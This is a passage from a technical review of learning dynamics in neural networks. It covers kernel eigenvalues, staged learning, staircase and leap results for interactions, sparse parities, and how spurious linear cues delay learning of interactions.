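For a fully connected network on plus-or-minus-one inputs, K depends only on the share of inputs on which x and x′ agree, so K(x, x′) = Φ(x·x′/d), where d is the number of inputs. Yang and Salman (2019) proved in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* that when the inputs are balanced and independent, each product of inputs is an eigenfunction of K. This means that multiplying K(x, x′) by the product evaluated at x′ and averaging over x′ gives the product evaluated at x times a number λ, its eigenvalue.

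To see why, write x′_i = x_i·z_i, where the z_i are also balanced signs. A product evaluated at x′ equals the product at x times the same product of the z_i, and x·x′/d is the mean of the z_i. The eigenvalue of a product of k inputs is therefore

λ_k = average of Φ(mean of all z_i) · z_1·z_2·…·z_k

which depends on k but not on which inputs are in the product. Each coefficient of the network now evolves on its own, at a rate of λ_k times its remaining error. Starting from zero, it equals

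c_S · (1 − exp(−λ_k·t))

Its half-time is 0.69/λ_k, whatever the value of c_S, so the strong claim holds exactly if λ_1 is larger than λ_2. For example, if the target is 0.01·x1 + x2·x3 and λ_1 is 100 times λ_2, the network has learned only 0.7% of the interaction when it has learned half of the linear effect. But the interaction's learned coefficient is already larger than the linear one, at 0.007 against 0.005, so a fixed threshold on coefficient size would give the opposite order.

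To find the size of λ_k, expand Φ in powers of the mean of the z_i. The average is non-zero only for terms that contain all of z_1 to z_k, and the lowest such term comes from the k-th power, which has a factor of 1/d^k. This gives

λ_k ≈ (k-th derivative of Φ at 0) / d^k

With d = 100, pairwise interactions take about 100 times as long to learn as linear effects, and three-way interactions about 10,000 times as long, up to constants that depend on Φ. For a two-layer ReLU network without biases that trains both layers, the first two derivatives of Φ are ½ and 3/(2π), so pairwise interactions take about 105 times as long as linear effects. Yang and Salman's limit theorem gives the same scaling when the inputs are Gaussian or uniform on a sphere.

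The kernel learns pairwise interactions slowly because there are 4,950 candidate pairs, compared with 100 linear terms, and it treats all the pairs alike because its features are fixed before training. Larger steps don't help, since the largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate. In the ReLU example, that eigenvalue belongs to the constant function, and at half the maximum stable learning rate, the half-time is 22 steps for a linear effect and 2,310 steps for a pairwise interaction.

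The eigenvalues don't always fall as interaction order increases. Yang and Salman prove only that they never rise from one even order to the next, or from one odd order to the next. The ReLU example has eigenvalue zero for three-way interactions but a positive one for four-way interactions, so it would learn four-way interactions but never three-way ones. If the activation is erf, a curve shaped like tanh, and there are no biases, every even order has eigenvalue zero. In their calculation for a 32-layer erf network with seven inputs and large random weights, all odd orders had the same eigenvalue when only the last layer was trained. Such a network would learn linear effects and three-, five- and seven-way interactions at the same speed.

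### Early training at moderate width

The kernel regime can require enormous widths, but early linear learning doesn't. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, proved that a two-layer network's outputs stay close to those of a particular linear model early in training. When only the first layer trains, they assume that

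- the inputs have mean zero and are linear mixtures of independent variables without heavy tails, and no direction's variance grows with d
- the number of examples and the number of hidden units both exceed about d^(1+α), for some α between 0 and ¼
- the labels are bounded, with no other condition on them

The starting weights must also cancel so that the network initially outputs zero. As d grows, the average squared gap between the network and the linear model then shrinks as a power of d. This holds for a number of steps proportional to d·log(d) divided by the learning rate. If no direction in the data has very small variance, the linear model has almost converged by the end of those steps. For the target a·x1 + x2·x3 with any fixed non-zero a, a network with enough inputs therefore learns nearly all of the linear effect before it learns much of the interaction. The network can leave the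 kernel regime afterwards.

Training the second layer may require more hidden units, about d^(2+α). It also gives the matching model an extra feature that depends on the length of the input vector. This feature is constant when every input is plus or minus one, because all such vectors have the same length. For continuous inputs, the squared length is a sum of squared inputs, so the feature is close to a sum of curved main effects. Hu and colleagues trained a ReLU network on a target that depends on this length, and the model with the extra feature tracked the network much better than a purely linear model did.

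They also tested the main prediction on 20,000 training examples, each with 50 Gaussian inputs and a label from a small random network. A network with 256 erf units and the linear model had indistinguishable losses for the first 1,000 steps, after which only the network kept improving. The gap between their outputs shrank as the number of inputs increased. The same pattern appeared for a fully connected and a convolutional network, each with four hidden layers, on photographs of cats and horses reduced to 192 input values. The theorem's assumptions exclude both the depth of these networks and the distribution of the photographs, so this is evidence that early linear learning occurs more widely than the theorem proves.

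### The number of examples limits the order too

The eigenvalue calculation assumes unlimited data. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) covers finite data, for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions. If the number of examples lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), and not too close to either, kernel methods of this type can fit only the target's polynomial part up to degree ℓ. For d = 100, this means roughly that between 100 and 10,000 examples are enough only for linear effects, and three-way interactions need more than a million.

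*The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-dimensional Kernel Methods* (Ghosh, Mei and Yu, 2021) shows how training time and the number of examples together limit what the model learns. With training time between d^j and d^(j+1) and the number of examples between d^s and d^(s+1), the model has learned the target up to degree j or s, whichever is smaller. In simulations with 400 inputs and 8,000 examples, the predicted stages were visible, but the steps were not completely sharp. Training beyond the data limit brings the training error to zero without adding higher-degree terms to the learned function. If a checkpoint study finds that a network never learns an interaction, the reason may be a lack of examples. A run with fresh data at every step would show whether it is.

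Weight sharing can reduce the amount of data needed to learn interactions. Ghosh and colleagues studied targets that don't change when the inputs shift around a circle. A kernel with the same symmetry behaves as though it had d times as many examples, so it can learn pairwise interactions from a dataset that would otherwise be large enough to learn only linear effects. With unlimited data, the symmetry doesn't change the order of learning.

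### Curved main effects can come after interactions

For continuous inputs, these results are about polynomial degree, which isn't the same as interaction order. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example x1³ − 3·x1, a main effect on which wide networks in the kernel regime do no better than a constant prediction until they have close to d³ examples, where d is the number of inputs. The interaction x1·x2 requires only about d² examples. In their simulations with 30 and 50 inputs, a linearised network failed to beat a constant prediction on the sum of x_i³ − 3·x_i over all inputs, which contains no interactions.

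Rotating the input axes doesn't change the kernel of a fully connected network, but it can turn an interaction into a pair of curved main effects. For example, if u = (x1 + x2)/√2 and v = (x1 − x2)/√2, then x1·x2 = (u² − v²)/2. The kernel therefore has to learn the interaction and the curved main effects at the same speed. Theory for the kernel regime thus supports the claim that networks learn linear effects first, but not the claim that they learn main effects first.

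### Unequal variances and convolution

Real inputs vary far more in some directions than in others. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, extend the eigenvalue formula to this case. They use the principal components of the data, which are uncorrelated weighted sums of the inputs. For a product of k different components,

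λ ≈ (a constant for order k) · (product of the k components' variances)

Suppose that two components have variance 10, a third has variance 0.1, and the constant for pairs is a hundredth of the constant for linear effects. In units of the linear constant, the product of the two high-variance components has eigenvalue 10·10/100 = 1, while the linear effect of the low-variance component has eigenvalue 0.1. The network learns the interaction ten times as fast as this linear effect, which reverses the order that the strong claim predicts. If the two effects are equally strong, this also contradicts the weak claim.

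Karkada and colleagues prove the formula for Gaussian data in two limiting cases. The formula also predicted measured eigenvalues well on several collections of photographs, but it was less accurate on handwritten digits and even less accurate on tabular data, which are less like Gaussian data.

Convolution changes the eigenvalues because each hidden unit receives only a small patch of the input. Hu and colleagues extend part of their argument to a very wide network with one convolutional layer, but only when its filters cover more than about √d inputs. An ordinary 3-by-3 filter on a 32-by-32 image covers 9 positions, well below the threshold of about 32. The eigenvalue calculation can instead be applied to each patch. With a one-dimensional filter of 9 balanced inputs and no pooling, two neighbouring inputs appear together in 8 patches, and learning their interaction takes about ten times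 as long as learning a linear effect, up to constants, regardless of the total number of inputs. Such a network cannot learn interactions between inputs too far apart to share a patch.

### What changes when the features can move

Some of the kernel's predictions seem to hold outside the kernel regime. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer ReLU networks, each on a single polynomial target, and the hidden units changed what they respond to during training. Training time was roughly proportional to 1/√λ instead of 1/λ, so a target with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller would take about 10 times as long to learn. Because each network learned only one target, the experiment measured how hard the targets are separately. It didn't test what happens when one network learns both a linear effect and an interaction.

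Other predictions fail, for example when the target is the output of one hidden unit, σ(w·x), whose weights the network has to find. Ghorbani and colleagues show that a linearised network learns the high-degree part of this target only if its width grows as a correspondingly high power of d. But gradient descent on a single unit can learn the whole target efficiently, because the unit's weight vector can rotate towards w.

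## Theory of networks that learn features

Once the hidden units can change what they respond to, the half-time of an effect depends on its strength and on what else the network has learned, unlike in the kernel regime, where it depends on neither. Strength affects the half-time even in a network that can represent only linear effects.

### Why strong effects grow faster

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the course of training for linear networks with hidden layers. Such a network outputs weighted sums of its inputs, but each coefficient is a product of weights from different layers. Take one input x with variance 1, one hidden unit and the target s·x. The network computes a·b·x, where b is the input weight and a is the output weight. With small steps and a suitable unit of time, gradient descent on squared loss gives

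rate of change of a = b·(s − a·b)

rate of change of b = a·(s − a·b)

If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, and the coefficient u = a·b follows

rate of change of u = 2u·(s − u)

A small u grows slowly at first, then speeds up and finally levels off at s. Solving for the time at which u gets from its starting value u_0 to s/2 gives

half-time = ln(s/u_0 − 1) / (2s)

The logarithm changes little with s, so the half-time is roughly proportional to 1/s. With u_0 = 0.000001, it is 3.6 for s = 2 and 13.1 for s = 0.5, and the ratio approaches four as u_0 shrinks. Without the hidden layer, the rate of change would be s − u and the half-time would be 0.69 for every s. (This is for plain gradient descent. Adam and Muon, two optimisers that rescale the updates, can change the dependence on s.)

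With many inputs and outputs, s becomes a singular value of the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. It measures how strongly one weighted sum of the inputs predicts one weighted sum of the outputs. Each such pair of weighted sums is called a mode. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and the starting weights are suitably aligned, each mode grows independently by the formula above. Saxe and colleagues also trained linear and tanh networks from small random weights, on 32 input patterns that each predicted 1,000 output features. The formula approximated learning in both networks reasonably well, though they caution that the match for nonlinear networks probably depends on the task.

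The order of learning depends on the number of outputs. A network that predicts 2·x1 on one output and 0.5·x2 on another has two modes and learns x1 first. A network that predicts 2·x1 + 0.5·x2 on a single output has only one mode, of strength 2.06, so both coefficients reach half their final size at the same time. The 1/s law therefore describes the order in which a network learns modes, all of them linear, and doesn't separate the linear effects in a single-output target.

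The same equation can describe interactions if the network doesn't have to find them. *Inductive Bias from Layerwise Structure and Backpropagation in Neural Networks* (Nam, 2024) studies a model with prebuilt features, in which each feature's coefficient is a product of two weights. If the features are x1 and x2·x3, each coefficient obeys the equation for u, and the model learns the stronger effect first. It therefore learns an interaction with coefficient 2 before a linear effect with coefficient 0.5, which contradicts the strong claim, and it learns effects with equal coefficients at the same time. So the layered structure alone doesn't favour linear effects. If a network does favour them, the reason must be that it has to discover which inputs to combine.

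Nam compares this model with a two-layer network trained on many tasks at once. Each task is to compute the product of a few bits, and the task frequencies follow a power law. The network learned the tasks abruptly, one after another. The model predicted this well, even though its features are fixed and the network has to learn features during training.

### Small networks inside large ones

Many nonlinear networks also learn in stages, with long plateaus in the loss between rapid drops. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how a wide network contains the solutions of narrower ones.

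If a network with one hidden unit is trained until its gradient is zero, adding a second unit with all-zero weights leaves the function unchanged and the gradient at zero. The new unit's output is zero, so changing its output weight has no effect, and its output weight is zero, so changing its input weights has no effect. Copying the existing unit and splitting its output weight between the two copies also preserves the function and the zero gradient. The best one-unit solution is therefore a point of zero gradient in the two-unit network. It is usually a saddle, because using the second unit properly would lower the loss. In the same way, two-unit solutions give points of zero gradient in three-unit networks, and so on.

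Certain paths between these saddles lie on invariant manifolds, which are sets of weights that training cannot leave. For example, two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. A unit with zero weights stays at zero, and in a ReLU network two units with proportional weights stay proportional. Under these constraints, a network with hundreds of units behaves like one with a few, which Zhang and colleagues call its effective units. If a small disturbance at a saddle breaks exactly one of these constraints, training follows a manifold with one more effective unit until it nears the next saddle.

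Random starting weights don't lie exactly on any such manifold, but training in linear networks still stays close to one because modes grow at different speeds. Suppose two modes have strengths 2 and 0.5 and the weights along both start at 0.001. The weights grow like exp(2t) and exp(0.5t), so when the stronger mode reaches 1, the weaker one has only reached 0.006. The network is then close to a solution with one effective unit.

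If a unit's output is quadratic in its weights, the separation in learning times is instead between units, and it comes from their random starting values. In a simple version, each weight v grows at the rate v². If two weights start at 0.010 and 0.009, the smaller is still at 0.08 when the larger reaches 1. One unit therefore grows large while the rest stay small, and then the process repeats.

None of this requires an early stage to be linear. For example, when inputs are plus or minus one, a network without biases whose units square their weighted sums goes through stages that each add pairwise interactions, and it has no linear effects at any point.

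### When the stages disappear

Whether the stages occur depends on the starting weights, the data and the activation function. According to Zhang and colleagues:

- Larger random starting weights shorten the plateaus, and with very large ones training generally doesn't pass near the saddles at all.
- If all the modes of a linear network are equally strong, the network learns them together after a single plateau at the start. Equal strengths in networks with quadratic units only shorten the later plateaus.
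- Extra units shorten the plateaus of linear self-attention, a simplified attention layer that is quadratic in its weights. They make little difference in linear networks.
- There are no intermediate stages if one unit can already represent the whole target, as in a linear network with one output.
- The early alignment of tanh units doesn't put the network on an invariant manifold, so stages are not guaranteed to follow.

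With moderately large starting weights, the plateaus in the loss curve fade, but the network still learns solutions of roughly increasing complexity. A smooth loss curve therefore doesn't rule out that a network learned simpler solutions first. The growth calculations cover only two-layer networks with linear or quadratic units, although simulations show similar stages in deeper networks.

### Staircases

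For targets on plus-or-minus-one inputs, there are results that say directly which interactions a network can find and when. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two targets that depend on three of d balanced, independent inputs:

- x1 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3
- x1·x2·x3

The two functions are equally hard for a kernel method, which needs at least on the order of d³ examples to learn either one, where d is the input dimension. A two-layer network whose hidden-layer weights are trained can learn the first function with a number of examples proportional to d, but that is not enough for it to learn the second.

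The expansion from the previous section shows why. The update to the weight on x2 contains the term w_1·c_12, where w_1 is the same unit's weight on x1. Starting weights are about 1/√d, which is 0.1 for d = 100, so this term is small at first. But the linear effect of x1 soon makes w_1 large, and the network then learns to use x2 almost as easily as if x2 had a linear effect. The update to the weight on x3 contains w_1·w_2·c_123, which becomes large once w_1 and w_2 are large. For the isolated product, w_1·w_2 starts at about 0.01 and there are no simpler effects to increase it.

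As the number of inputs d grows, the starting weights on the relevant inputs shrink towards zero. For the target x1 + x1·x2·x3, the updates to w_2 and w_3 are then each proportional to the other weight, so if both weights start at zero, they stay there. Abbe and colleagues prove that some weights get stuck in this way unless the products in the target can be ordered so that each one adds at most one new input, which they call the merged-staircase property. The target x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x1·x2·x3·x4 has this property, and the network can pick up all four inputs from their linear effects before it learns the interaction. The target x1 + x1·x2 + x3·x4 lacks the property because x3·x4 adds two new inputs at once.

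They also trained a network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden units on a staircase of four equally strong products, from x1 up to x1·x2·x3·x4. Averaged over ten runs, the coefficients appeared in order of degree, as the weak claim predicts. When they left x1·x2 out of the target, the network took about d² examples (10,000 at d = 100) to start learning the remaining interactions. Leaving out x1·x2·x3 as well raised this to about d^2.7 (250,000). Both figures come from a single value of d, so they don't measure how the number of examples needed grows with d.

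The property guarantees learning for almost all, but not all, choices of coefficients. In the equations for very large d, a network fails to fit x1 + x2 + x3 + x1·x2·x3 when all coefficients are 1, because the target treats the three inputs alike and each unit's weights on them stay equal to one another. Changing two of the linear coefficients to 0.99 and 1.01 let the network learn the target. Giving the terms in a planted task exactly equal strengths can therefore cause a plateau that comes from the symmetry rather than the interaction order.

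### How the leap sets the training time

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extend this to targets with missing steps. Arrange the products in the target so that the largest number of new inputs that any one of them adds is as small as possible. That number is the leap. They conjecture that SGD with one fresh example per step needs about d^max(leap − 1, 1) steps, up to logarithmic factors:

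| Target | Leap | Steps | Steps for d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3 | 1 | d | 100 |
| x1·x2 | 2 | d | 100 |
| x1·x2·x3 | 3 | d² | 10,000 |
| x1 + x1·x2·x3·x4 | 3 | d² | 10,000 |
| x1·x2·x3·x4 | 4 | d³ | 1,000,000 |

Each step updates d weights per unit, so the total computing time is about d^max(leap, 2).

A rough calculation gives the exponent. Suppose a unit has to find k inputs at once, with k at least 3, and let η be the step size and T the number of steps. Each relevant weight grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other k − 1, all of which start at about 1/√d. Growing from such small values takes a total training time η·T of about d^((k−2)/2). Each example also adds noise of about η to each weight, which accumulates to about η·√T over T steps. This total has to stay below 1/√d, or the noise would exceed the starting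 weights. Combining the two conditions gives T of about d^(k−1).

Abbe and colleagues prove a version of the conjecture for Gaussian inputs and nested products that each add at least two new factors. The proof assumes that the layers are trained one after the other and that the size of the weights is limited. Ordinary training seems to behave the same way. When they trained both layers together, with d = 100 inputs and 300 hidden units, on x1 plus the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 inputs, the network learned the four terms in roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps. The five-way and nine-way products took the same power of d because each adds four new inputs.

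A network can find the relevant inputs without having fitted their effect. On the Gaussian version of the three-step staircase with 50 inputs, a two-layer network quickly found all three inputs but had difficulty fitting the products, while a five-layer network did better. An interaction's half-time can therefore come well after the time predicted from the leap.

In the table, a linear effect and an isolated pairwise interaction require the same power of d, whereas in the kernel regime with 100 inputs, the interaction took about 100 times as long as the linear effect. When features can change during training, the weights on the two interacting inputs reinforce each other and grow exponentially from about 1/√d. They reach a size of 1 after ln(√d) time constants, which is 2.3 for d = 100 and 4.6 for d = 10,000. The growth rate is proportional to the interaction's coefficient. With fixed coefficients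 and enough inputs, the network should still learn the linear effect first, but with ordinary numbers of inputs the gap is small, and a stronger interaction or a different activation function could reverse the order.

### Interactions that overtake simpler ones

Because the leap counts new inputs, a high-order interaction can come before a low-order one. Consider

x1 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3 + x4·x5

In the limit of large d, the weights on x4 and x5 start at zero, and neither can grow while the other is zero. The rest of the target is uncorrelated with x4·x5, so the network learns the rest as though that term were absent. It therefore learns the three-way interaction after a number of examples proportional to d, while the pairwise one takes more by logarithmic factors. With 100 inputs, this gap might be too small to see. A four-step staircase plus the isolated product x5·x6·x7 should give a clearer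 result, since the four-way interaction takes about d steps and the isolated three-way one takes about d², which is a hundred times as many when d = 100. In both examples the network still learns the linear effect of x1 first, so they contradict the claim that networks learn lower-order interactions before higher-order ones, but not the claim that they learn linear effects before interactions.

For Gaussian inputs, the leap counts powers as well as inputs. The curved main effect x1³ − 3·x1 has leap 3 and the interaction x1·x2 has leap 2, so the network should learn the interaction first, as in the kernel regime. But the curved effect is easier to learn when the target also includes a linear effect of the same input. When Abbe and colleagues trained a five-layer network with 500 inputs on x1³ − 3·x1, training stalled on a plateau. The plateau disappeared when they added x1 to the target.

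A related quantity, the information exponent, applies to targets that depend on a single direction w·x. For Gaussian inputs, it is the lowest nonzero degree in the target's expansion in Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated under that distribution. Gérard Ben Arous, Reza Gheissari and Aukosh Jagannath introduced it and showed that, for a target with exponent k and d-dimensional inputs, online SGD takes about d^max(k − 1, 1) steps, up to logarithms. This is the length of the initial search for a single unit that has to rotate towards w. The information exponent describes only the start of training, whereas the leap also covers later plateaus.

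### What happens during the plateau

The loss barely moves while a network is still learning an isolated product. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* using sparse parities, where the label is the product of k out of n random signs. They trained several architectures, including two-layer networks and transformers, with n up to 30 and k up to 4. At the best learning rate, every architecture solved the task within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of runs, although transformers and the narrowest networks needed larger batches.

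SGD does not seem to find the right inputs by random search. If it did, some runs should succeed early, but none did in a million runs. The time to success also depended mostly on the starting weights and very little on which examples the network saw.

From the first step, the gradient contains information about which inputs are relevant. Consider a ReLU unit with 101 inputs, all weights equal to 1, and the label x1·x2. The average gradient is 0.04 in size for the weights on x1 and x2 and 0.0004 for all the others. With 10,000 examples, the standard error is 0.007, so the two relevant inputs stand out. For a product of four inputs, the gradients for the relevant weights are only 0.0004 in size, and detecting them takes about 10,000 times as many examples. With n inputs, the signal for a k-way product shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), so the number of examples needed grows as n^(k−1), the same exponent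 as in the leap conjecture.

Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training and found that it rose steadily while the loss stayed flat. For an idealised architecture and k of at least 3, they also proved that gradient descent with very small steps spends almost all of its time above 49% error and then improves quickly. So the network is already making progress on the interaction during the plateau, and if the target also contained linear effects, it would make this progress while learning them.

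Width can partly make up for a shortage of examples. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, show that a network needs only about k units to represent a known k-way product, but far more resources to discover an unknown one. They define effective width as the number of independent functions needed to approximate the outputs of the hidden units. In their model of training, with non-negative starting weights, the number of fresh examples times the effective width must reach d^(k−1), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of inputs. Ignoring constants, a three-way product among 100 inputs could take 1,000 examples at an effective width of 10, or 100 examples at an effective width of 100. Units that respond almost identically don't add to the effective width. This might help explain why Barak and colleagues found that widening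 ordinary networks beyond a certain size no longer sped up learning.

### Reusing examples lowers some of the barriers

The leap conjecture assumes that the network sees each example once, but in practice training often passes over the same data many times. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) shows that using each batch twice lets gradient descent overcome the limits set by the leap and the information exponent for many targets, with exceptions that include certain symmetric functions. Gradient descent with reused batches can also outperform one-pass SGD that has more data.

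The advantage comes from the labels. A first step on an example with label y shifts a unit's weighted sum for that example by an amount proportional to y. If the batch has about d examples, this shift doesn't vanish as d grows. The second gradient multiplies y by the slope at the shifted point, so it contains a term in y². This term can depend linearly on an input even when y has no linear effect from it. For example, if y = x2·x3·x4 + x2·x3·x4·x5, then y² = 2 + 2·x5, and the network can detect x5 as though it had a linear effect.

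However, if the target is a single product of signs, y² is always 1, so this route gives no information. Barak and colleagues cite a known lower bound that is consistent with this. With a constant level of noise in the gradients, gradient descent on any architecture needs a number of steps that grows as n raised to a power proportional to k.

Reusing examples can still reduce how many different ones a network needs. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that d^max(leap/2, 1) examples are enough, so a four-way product would take about d² examples instead of d³. Barak and colleagues trained networks with repeated passes over small fixed samples and a penalty on large weights, and the networks still learned sparse parities. In some of these runs, the networks first memorised the sample and predicted new examples correctly only much later, a delay known as grokking. Researchers who stop saving checkpoints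 once the training error reaches zero would wrongly conclude that such a network never learns the interaction.

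## Experiments with planted linear effects and interactions

The theory so far mostly covers targets that add a linear effect to an interaction. LaBonte and Muthukumar instead study a label that can be predicted from either one. Each of the d inputs is plus or minus one, the label is −x1·x2, and x3 agrees with the label with probability 1 − λ. The other d − 3 inputs are noise.

At λ = 0.1, the label's correlation with x3 is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and its correlation with x1 or x2 alone is zero. The target is therefore a pure interaction, and x3 is a linear cue that predicts the label without being part of the target. Because x3 predicts the label less well than the interaction does, only the strong claim implies that the network learns x3 first.

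The network has two layers of weights and ReLU units, and SGD trains both layers at once on fresh batches. Glasgow (2024) proved in *SGD Finds Then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* that such a network can learn the interaction alone from about d examples, up to powers of log d. That result is the baseline for measuring the cue's effect.

### A head start for the linear cue

Each unit starts with an input weight vector of length θ and an output weight a of θ or −θ. Its weight on any one input is then about θ/√d, or 0.1θ for d = 100. To represent the interaction, units with positive a need opposite weights on x1 and x2, and units with negative a need equal ones. Per unit of learning rate, the first update moves a unit's weights by about

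- a·(½ − λ) towards the linear cue
- a·(√2/4)·P towards the interaction

where P is the probability that x1 and x2 decide whether the unit is on. With 100 inputs of similar weight, P is only about 11%, which makes the interaction's update 0.04a, as in the earlier calculation for ReLU units. At λ = 0.1 the cue's update is ten times as large, and with 10,000 inputs it is a hundred times as large.

However, LaBonte and Muthukumar find that the cue and the interaction soon multiply at a similar rate in this early stage, before the cue starts to suppress the interaction. The weights on x1 and x2 reinforce each other and grow exponentially, as the previous section explained. The cue also grows exponentially, because its update is proportional to a, which soon grows along with it. The cue is ahead because its initial push is of order θ, while the interaction's is smaller by a factor of about √d.

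The same formulas suggest that the strong claim should fail when the linear cue is too weak. With d = 100, the two first updates are equal at λ = 0.46, where x3 agrees with the label 54% of the time and explains 0.6% of the label's variance. A weaker cue has no initial advantage. This threshold falls as the number of inputs grows, so a test of the strong claim should use weak cues and few inputs.

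### Three phases of training

Sign alignment comes first. A unit with positive a helps predict the label from x3 only if its weight on x3 is also positive, and about half the units start with the wrong sign. Those weights are small, so they change sign quickly, typically in about five steps with d = 100, λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.05.

The cue then grows exponentially until it dominates every unit, and the network predicts x3 on almost all inputs. The number of steps in this phase is proportional to log(log d) divided by the learning rate.

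The cue then suppresses the interaction for most of the remaining training. Under the logistic loss, each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. Once the network is confident in x3, the examples where x3 is right contribute very little. If the examples where x3 is wrong are rare enough, the interaction almost stops growing.

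LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that after the number of steps that would be enough to learn the interaction alone, up to constants and in some cases a log(log d) factor, the network classifies nearly all examples correctly where x3 agrees with the label and nearly all incorrectly where it doesn't. The proof assumes that

- λ is much smaller than 1/log(d), so the disagreeing examples become rarer as d grows
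- the learning rate is much smaller than 1/log³(d)
- the network has many more than log⁵(d) units, but no more than a power of d
- the starting weights are small, and each batch has many more than d·log⁶(d)/θ² examples

Only the last phase needs the condition on λ, so the cue's early lead also holds at fixed values of λ. The theorem describes the network at a particular time, so it doesn't rule out the network learning the interaction with more training. It also isn't clear whether the theorem covers λ = 0.1 at d = 100, where 1/log(d) is 0.22.

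### How much a learned cue slows the interaction

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, calculate the slowdown for fixed λ. (They use λ for the rate of agreement, but here it remains the rate of disagreement.) Suppose one part of the network has learned the cue and gives the best probabilities available from it alone. Examples where the cue is right make up 1 − λ of the data, and each pulls with strength λ. Examples where it is wrong make up λ of the data, and each pulls with strength 1 − λ. The total pull towards the interaction is 2λ(1 − λ), compared with ½ if there were no cue, so the cue multiplies it by 4λ(1 − λ):

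| Agreement between cue and label | λ | Remaining pull | Slowdown if the pull alone sets the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 96% | 1.04 times |
| 80% | 0.2 | 64% | 1.6 times |
| 90% | 0.1 | 36% | 2.8 times |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4% | 25 times |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | never learned |

This roughly matches their experiments, in which training time changed little until agreement reached about 80% and then rose steeply. Even at 99% agreement, the network eventually learned the true rule perfectly from fresh data. The formula applies when the network has learned the cue but almost none of the interaction. The slowdown weakens later because the interaction starts to correct the examples that the cue gets wrong.

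LaBonte and Muthukumar also ran simulations with 100 inputs, 10 hidden units and batches of 5,000. At λ = 0.1, the cue grew as predicted and the interaction stayed suppressed. With larger λ, several units learned the interaction after about 500 steps. The cue's weights overshot the level that matches its reliability and then shrank, which weakened the suppression. The units split into two groups, one that learned the interaction and had small weights on x3, and one that did the reverse. The network never fully stopped using the cue.

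They also solve simplified equations for a single unit. With g = ln((1 − λ)/λ), the cue's weight settles at √g, and the interaction then grows exponentially from its starting size w_0 at rate 2λ(1 − λ)·g. It catches up after

ln(√g/w_0) / (2λ(1 − λ)·g)

units of time, where a unit of time is one step divided by the learning rate. With w_0 = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.05, this is about 370 steps at λ = 0.1 and 1,700 at λ = 0.01. The equations therefore predict a delay at every λ above zero, and suppression in a short run may only mean that training stopped too soon. The formula is unreliable near λ = ½, where the assumption that a equals the cue's weight would make a useless cue stop the interaction from growing.

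Learning order is also harder to measure in these runs. The target's coefficient on x3 is zero, so the cue has no half-time as defined earlier, and the network's coefficient on x3 can rise and then fall. A researcher can instead track accuracy on examples where x3 disagrees with the label. This accuracy falls below 50% while the network relies on x3 and recovers as the network learns the interaction.

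### Cues that are themselves interactions

Qiu and colleagues vary the complexity of the cue as well as its reliability. In one set of tasks, the label is a product of some inputs, and the cue is a shorter product of other inputs. They train a network with 100 hidden units and count the epochs until its predictions have a correlation of 0.95 with the true rule on balanced data. They repeat each setting 30 times.

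Cues with lower interaction order slowed learning of the true rule more, but even cues almost as complex as the rule slowed it substantially. The network learns a simple cue early, so the pull toward the rule is reduced for more of the training. When a four-way cue agreed with a ten-way rule on 90% of examples, the network first relied entirely on the cue and only later learned the rule. Since both the cue and the rule are interactions, a cue doesn't have to be linear to slow learning of the rule.

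The first gradient again helps explain which is learned first. For a cue of order s and a rule of order c on n inputs, the cue's gradient is about (1 − 2λ)·n^((c−s)/2) times the rule's, ignoring constants. At n = 100 and 90% agreement (λ = 0.1), a two-way cue has about 80 times the gradient of a four-way rule. If the two orders are equal, the factor is 1 − 2λ, so the cue's first gradient is smaller than the rule's unless the cue always agrees with the rule.

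In their other tasks, the cue is a staircase of 7 steps and the rule is a staircase of 14. The label is the sign of x1 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3 and so on, and the cue has the same form on other inputs. The network learned the cue and the rule at the same time, although the cue is simpler. Within each staircase, the coefficients appeared from low order to high. These results are compatible because both staircases begin with a linear effect, so a network can learn low-order terms first without learning the simpler of two rules first.

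The difference matters for Just Train Twice, which trains a network briefly and then gives extra weight to the examples it got wrong, assuming that a misleading cue caused the mistakes. Qiu and colleagues found that the method picked out the right examples when the cue and rule were single products. On staircases, the overlap between the examples it selected and those where the cue was wrong stayed below 0.5 (1 is a perfect match), and retraining didn't improve accuracy on the worst-performing group.

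### When the delay becomes permanent

With a fixed training set, a network may never learn a rule that it would otherwise learn late. When Qiu and colleagues trained on 20,000 fixed examples of the product task, many runs ended with little correlation with the true rule.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) reports an even stronger effect. Its data have 50 coordinates, each of which predicts the label perfectly. In one coordinate, a single cut separates the classes. In each of the other 49, the classes alternate across five intervals, or slabs, so a classifier needs four cuts.

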